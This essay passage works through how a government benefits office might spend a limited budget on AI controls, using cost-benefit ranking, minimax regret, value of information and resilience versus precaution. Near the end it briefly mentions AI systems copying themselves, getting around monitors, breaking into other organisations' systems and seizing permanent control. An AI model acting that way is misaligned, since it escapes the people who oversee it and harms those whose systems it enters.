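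The office should buy the other three controls whether hallucination causes £4m of harm or £40m, as long as the hallucination control prevents only £1m of it.

Buying controls in order of the last column also gives the best set here, and this method usually comes close to the best. *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) compared several ways of spending a fixed budget in simulations. Formulas based only on the size of each risk achieved as little as 60 percent of the possible reduction in harm. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98 to 100 percent, except with the smallest budgets.

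The ranking can still miss the best set of controls when a control can't be bought in part. With £900,000, an official who follows the last column would buy the same three controls and prevent £1.5m, but the hallucination and prompt injection controls together cost £900,000 and prevent £1.6m. Four controls make only 16 possible sets, so the office can check them all.

Some controls can be bought in smaller amounts, and the first pound spent on them usually does more good than the last. Each pound should go where its marginal benefit, the extra harm it would prevent, is greatest. Suppose the first £100,000 of testing for hallucination prevents £0.5m of harm, the second £0.2m and the third £0.1m, while the same three steps for prompt injection prevent £0.3m, £0.25m and £0.2m. An office with £300,000 should spend £100,000 on hallucination and £200,000 on prompt injection, which prevents £1.05m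 of harm. Spending it all on hallucination would prevent £0.8m.

Agencies have often judged their budgets by comparing spending with the size of each risk. Hammitt reports in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* that staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency found that its resources followed public perception more than the risks the staff thought largest. Such a mismatch is a good reason to question a budget, but spending in proportion to risk would not necessarily have improved it, because some large risks have no affordable control.

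Each of the benefits office's four controls prevents more harm than it costs. An extra £600,000 would pay for the hallucination control as well and prevent another £1m of harm, so the office has a good case for a larger budget.

### Controls that overlap or do damage

The office could also pay £500,000 for staff to check every refusal before it goes out. This would prevent £0.5m of harm from hallucination, £0.2m from prompt injection and £0.3m from unequal errors, a total of £1m. If the official lists it only as a hallucination control, it looks like the worst value available, because it prevents only £1 of harm per pound. The staff checks and the prompt injection control together would use the whole £800,000 and prevent £1.6m of harm, more than the original three controls.

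But that total assumes that the two controls stop different attacks. If the prompt injection control already stops every attack that staff would have caught, the total counts £0.2m twice. The pair then prevents only £1.4m, and the original three are better. A catalogue such as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, which classifies more than 2,200 measures partly by the risks they address, can help an office find controls that address several risks. The office would still have to estimate how much those controls overlap in its own system.

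Controls can also fail together, for example if two of them use the same language model to spot suspicious documents. A priority list doesn't account for this because it scores each control separately. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, recommends choosing the whole set at once, as an investor chooses a portfolio, because ranking doesn't maximize the benefit when the effects of controls are uncertain and correlated.

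Some controls make another failure worse. In several experiments, for example, adversarial training reduced fairness. If the prompt injection control also rejected unusual but legitimate documents, many of them from claimants writing in a second language, and this added £0.25m of harm from unequal errors, its net benefit would fall to £0.35m. The original three controls would then prevent only £1.25m of harm. Leaving the staff checks aside, the best choice would be the hallucination and poisoning controls, at £1.3m. The official who went by size would have chosen the right set, but only by luck. If lawmakers gave extra weight to harm to people in hardship, an even smaller side effect could change the choice.

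A legal minimum for each failure changes the answer again. Suppose the law requires at least a basic measure against each of the four, and that a basic measure costs £100,000 and prevents £0.1m. The poisoning control already costs £100,000, so it meets the requirement. The office can no longer afford its best set, because adding a basic measure against hallucination would bring the cost to £900,000. It can now prevent at most £1.1m, by buying the prompt injection and poisoning controls and basic measures against the other two failures.

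The new duty therefore increases the total harm by £0.4m, because it came without extra funding. With another £100,000, the office could obey the law, keep its original three controls and prevent £1.6m of harm. Lawmakers may still want an unfunded minimum, for example because they think every claimant has a right to some protection from discrimination, but they should know how much more harm other claimants would suffer as a result.

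The figures in the table are estimates, and some errors matter more than others. Assuming the hallucination control removes a quarter of the harm from hallucination, however large that harm is, the office should switch to funding the hallucination and poisoning controls only if the harm exceeds £4.8m. It doesn't need to find out whether the harm is £3m or £4m, because the decision would be the same.

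### Two futures with unknown odds

For some harms, nobody can say even roughly whether they are above or below such a limit. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) distinguish risk from uncertainty in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, an article for the OECD's website on AI policy. Uncertainty means that people can't reliably estimate how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, or both.

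The benefits office now gets a separate grant of £500,000, enough for one of two security measures. Option C fixes known weaknesses and prevents £1m of harm whether attacks stay rare or become common. Option D isolates the AI system from the payment system and prevents £0.2m of harm if attacks stay rare, but £6m if they become common.

If *p* is the chance that attacks become common, the expected harm that D prevents is:

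- £0.2m × (1 − *p*) + £6m × *p*

This exceeds £1m when *p* is more than about 14 percent. Two officials who put the chance at 30 and 60 percent can therefore agree to buy D without agreeing on the probability. The formula is less helpful if the office's experts think the chance could be anywhere from 5 to 40 percent.

Planners who cannot assign probabilities can choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) defines regret as the extra cost of a decision compared with the best decision for the future that actually occurs.

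| | Regret if attacks stay rare | Regret if attacks become common | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option C | £0 | £5m | £5m |
| Option D | £0.8m | £0 | £0.8m |

D is better by this rule, because its largest possible regret is £0.8m. Someone who compared only the options' smallest possible benefits would choose C, which guarantees £1m, while D guarantees £0.2m.

Minimising regret has an advantage over minimising the largest possible loss. Suppose hackers disable the government's entire payment network, and the office loses £50m with C and £50.1m with D. An office minimising its largest loss would choose C to save £0.1m, even though D might save millions in a more likely future. An office minimising its largest regret would give that £0.1m difference little weight.

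Britain's National Grid has used the method, which planners also call "least worst regret", to choose reinforcements to the electricity network. The method suits public bodies partly because a fixed procedure makes it harder to accuse officials of favouring a particular company.

### When an imagined extreme decides everything

The method depends on a good list of futures, because adding one can change the choice even if nobody says how likely it is. One official might add a future in which D malfunctions, stops payments for a week and causes £10m of harm. D's worst regret would rise to £11m, so the office should choose C. A colleague could then add an attack so large that D would prevent £30m of harm. C's worst regret would rise to £29m, so the office should go back to D.

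Anderson and Zachary make the same objection in general terms. Planners who avoid choosing arbitrary probabilities may instead choose a few scenarios just as arbitrarily. The problem is especially clear when the decision is about a single quantity. In *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, Zachary (2016) studied how much generating capacity Britain should buy years in advance. Under an assumption about costs that usually holds, two extreme scenarios determine the answer, and adding more moderate ones doesn't change it.

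Even an option the office rejects can change the result. A supplier might offer option E, a fact-checking system that prevents £6.5m of harm if attacks stay rare. The office would have to switch it off if attacks became common. The worst regrets would then be £5.5m for C, £6.3m for D and £6m for E. The office should now choose C instead of D, although neither has changed. As Anderson and Zachary point out, this gives companies a way to game the process. The company selling C could benefit from getting E onto the list, even if it had no hope of selling E.

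A reasonable compromise is to set rough limits on the probabilities. The office might agree that the chance of common attacks is between 10 and 40 percent, and that the chance of D stopping all payments is at most 1 percent. Anderson and Zachary describe methods like this, in which planners consider the worst set of probabilities within the limits. With only C and D on the list, the highest expected regret would be £2m for C and about £0.8m for D. The malfunction adds only about £0.1m to D's figure, so it no longer determines the choice. Setting the limit at 1 percent also gives people a specific figure to dispute.

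### Paying for information first

Sometimes the best first use of the budget is a test to find out how likely attacks are to become common. If that chance is 20 percent, D prevents an expected £1.36m and C prevents £1m. An office that knew for certain what would happen would choose C if attacks were going to stay rare and D otherwise, and would prevent £2m on average. That is £640,000 more than D alone, so knowing the answer in advance is worth more than the whole grant.

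Real tests are less reliable. Suppose a three-month trial predicts correctly 80 percent of the time, whether or not attacks become common. After a warning, the chance of common attacks would be 50 percent, and the office should buy D. After an all-clear, the chance would be about 6 percent, and the office should buy C. The office would prevent £1.67m of harm on average, so the trial is worth about £310,000.

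A trial that was right only 60 percent of the time would be worth nothing. Even after an all-clear, the chance of common attacks would be slightly over 14 percent, so the office would buy D whatever the result. Before paying for any study, officials should ask which result would change their decision.

Money spent on information also can't be spent on controls. If a £100,000 trial came out of the office's original £800,000, the remaining £700,000 would prevent at most £1.3m of harm instead of £1.5m. The trial would still be worth buying, because the £310,000 it adds is more than the £200,000 reduction.

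Governments can also pay for information about risks that have no history. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The results would depend heavily on the chosen scenarios, but officials could at least compare the estimated losses with the cost of controls.

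The evidence also has to arrive in time. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers, suggests asking anyone who proposes a policy what evidence would change their mind, and whether they expect it before the chance to act has passed. Régis and colleagues write that governments can either act on limited information or wait for conclusive data that may come too late. They also cite OECD figures showing that adoption continues in the meantime, with the share of firms using AI rising from 8.7 percent in 2023 to 20.2 percent in 2025.

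### Deciding now when to act later

An office that can't wait for evidence can choose C now and decide in advance what would make it buy D. For example, it might commit to buying D once it detects 50 attempted prompt injections in a month. FAS recommends that governments do something similar by tracking a few early-warning indicators, such as how long AI systems can work on their own, and tying them to decision points.

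This plan requires another £500,000 in reserve. If the chance of common attacks is 20 percent, the expected extra cost is £100,000. If buying D late still brings the total harm prevented to £5m when attacks are common, the office can expect to prevent £1.8m, or £1.7m after subtracting the extra cost, compared with £1.36m from buying D immediately. But if attacks do most of their damage before D is ready, the plan is worse than buying D immediately. The two options break even if the plan prevents £3.3m of harm when attacks are common.

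The threshold has to allow for delays. If attacks double every month and D takes three months to install, the office must order D by the time attacks reach an eighth of the level it wants to avoid. The office also needs an indicator that attackers can't easily hide from, because 50 detected attempts might mean 60 real ones or 6,000.

Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for officials to talk themselves out of acting once it is reached, but only if they have also set aside the money and decided who gives the order. OpenAI had promised safeguards for models with Critical hacking ability before Astra existed, but it still had no written standard for those safeguards when Astra arrived.

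*Radical Optionality* applies similar reasoning to governments. It assumes that there is a real possibility that AI will change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did within the next ten years, and that the risks and benefits are deeply uncertain. It argues for keeping a broad range of options open. For example, before it knows which rules it will need, a government could hire people who can evaluate AI models. Like insurance, this costs money even if the worst never happens.

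### Building resilience instead of predicting

In a guide for policymakers written with support from the Canadian AI institute Mila, Régis and colleagues recommend putting more effort into resilience, the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. Traditional risk management tries to predict the likelihood and impact of harm and then find the best response. To build resilience, the guide suggests reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads and staying able to adapt as people learn more.

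The benefits office could reduce vulnerability by denying the AI system access to records it doesn't need. To limit the spread of harm, it could cap how many payments the system can stop in an hour. The cap works whether the cause is a hallucination, a poisoned model, an attacker or an ordinary software bug, so the office doesn't have to predict which will happen. To stay adaptable, the office could keep enough trained staff to process claims by hand and avoid a contract that ties it to one supplier.

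A table like the one for C and D tends to undervalue such measures because it leaves out the futures that nobody thought of, which is where a cap on payments is most useful. In any future the table does list, a specialised control may well do better than the cap.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, the RAND researcher Brian Jackson (2026) expects unforeseen failures to be common. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because nobody can foresee how several failures will interact. Adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to such systems should make these accidents more frequent. Jackson therefore recommends judging AI by its net benefit. An office that saves £5m a year with AI but loses £3m to accidents does worse than a more cautious one that saves £4m and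 loses £1m.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat reducing uncertainty as a major policy goal and resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They developed the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepts that AI may affect jobs slowly, but thinks its dangerous abilities emerge so unpredictably that governments may have to stop companies from releasing some products.

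Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions depend on a single barrier. Limits on nuclear weapons have been costly but partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent, since the main techniques are widely known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To stop dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to control more and more research and software, and one breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat those controls.

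Their main precedent is computer security. When viruses and worms spread across the internet, the lasting response was to pay people for reporting flaws, improve browsers and operating systems, and install fixes faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. For years, people have had free access to programs that find software flaws far faster than humans can, and defenders have benefited because they know their own systems best.

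The precedent is encouraging for companies with good security teams, but less so for a school or a small hospital that takes months to install an update. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this. They say that attackers had the upper hand for a time in the early internet and could again with AI, and that schools, hospitals and power grids need public money for their defences. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to co-operate, which the US government does badly. A restriction on AI companies is easier to order, partly because fewer people have to act.

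Temporary restrictions and resilience can work together. A restriction that delays attackers by four months is valuable to a hospital only if the hospital uses the time to fix its systems. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) combines the two by recommending investment in resilience, compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and a debate about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off-limits. Britain's AI minister has also urged countries to strengthen and build defenses, according to Ahmed's *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (2026).

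### Harms that allow no recovery

The usual argument for resilience assumes that people will still be able to recover. If the benefits office halves the time it takes to restore payments, it roughly halves the harm from each interruption. Faster recovery does not help after a disaster that kills everyone, or after AI systems have permanently taken control from the people who would organise the recovery. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, want governments to prepare for such dangers. Their paper *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) argues that the world has governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI.

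Precaution means limiting an activity before anyone has proved that it will cause harm. It makes most sense when the harm is permanent. Suppose the office wants to give an AI agent access to claimants' medical records. Starting now instead of after six months of testing would save £0.3m, but there is a 5 percent chance that a flaw the testing would have fixed will cause a leak, doing £10m of harm. A leak of medical records is permanent, so the expected loss from starting now is £0.5m. That is more than the saving, so the office should wait. If it could repair most of the damage afterwards, leaving only £2m, the expected loss would be £0.1m and it should start now.

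Small chances of a permanent disaster also add up. A 1 percent chance each year comes to about 40 percent over 50 years, and a society can't make up for extinction in one year with good results in the others. So a policy with a high average benefit can still be a bad one to repeat indefinitely.

Precaution has the same weakness as regret, because people can imagine a permanent disaster from almost any technology. It can also do permanent harm. If the office shuts down its AI system to prevent an unlikely attack and claims then take three months longer to process, some claimants may lose their homes. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes right, but want stronger reasons for it when less restrictive alternatives exist, when the burden falls on people who didn't cause the harm, or when a government bypasses normal lawmaking. They note that the US government once restricted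 the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations lifted those limits, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

A precaution is easier to justify if officials can describe a credible path to the harm and say what evidence would end the restriction. OpenAI's August pause on some Astra work roughly fits, since the work could resume once it met stricter security requirements. A permanent ban based on a danger that no test could rule out would need a much stronger argument.

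The two sides disagree less about biological weapons than their general positions suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend checking orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. They call these measures resilience, but all of them can stop an attack before it happens, and they would also help against attackers who don't use AI. Someone who fears an unrecoverable pandemic therefore has good reason to fund them. The two sides still disagree about whether to restrict the AI models as well. The answer depends on how long a restriction would hold and how good the other defences are.

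Loss of control is harder to settle this way. A DNA supplier can refuse an order no matter who places it, but there may be no such checkpoint for an AI system that copies itself or gets around its monitors. Resilience would still help with small cases, such as the agents that broke into other organisations' systems in July 2026, because people noticed and could respond. The two sides disagree about whether it would help against a far more capable system. Even *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, which rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is merely a new tool, concludes that their policies may be right, because defenders must not fall behind.
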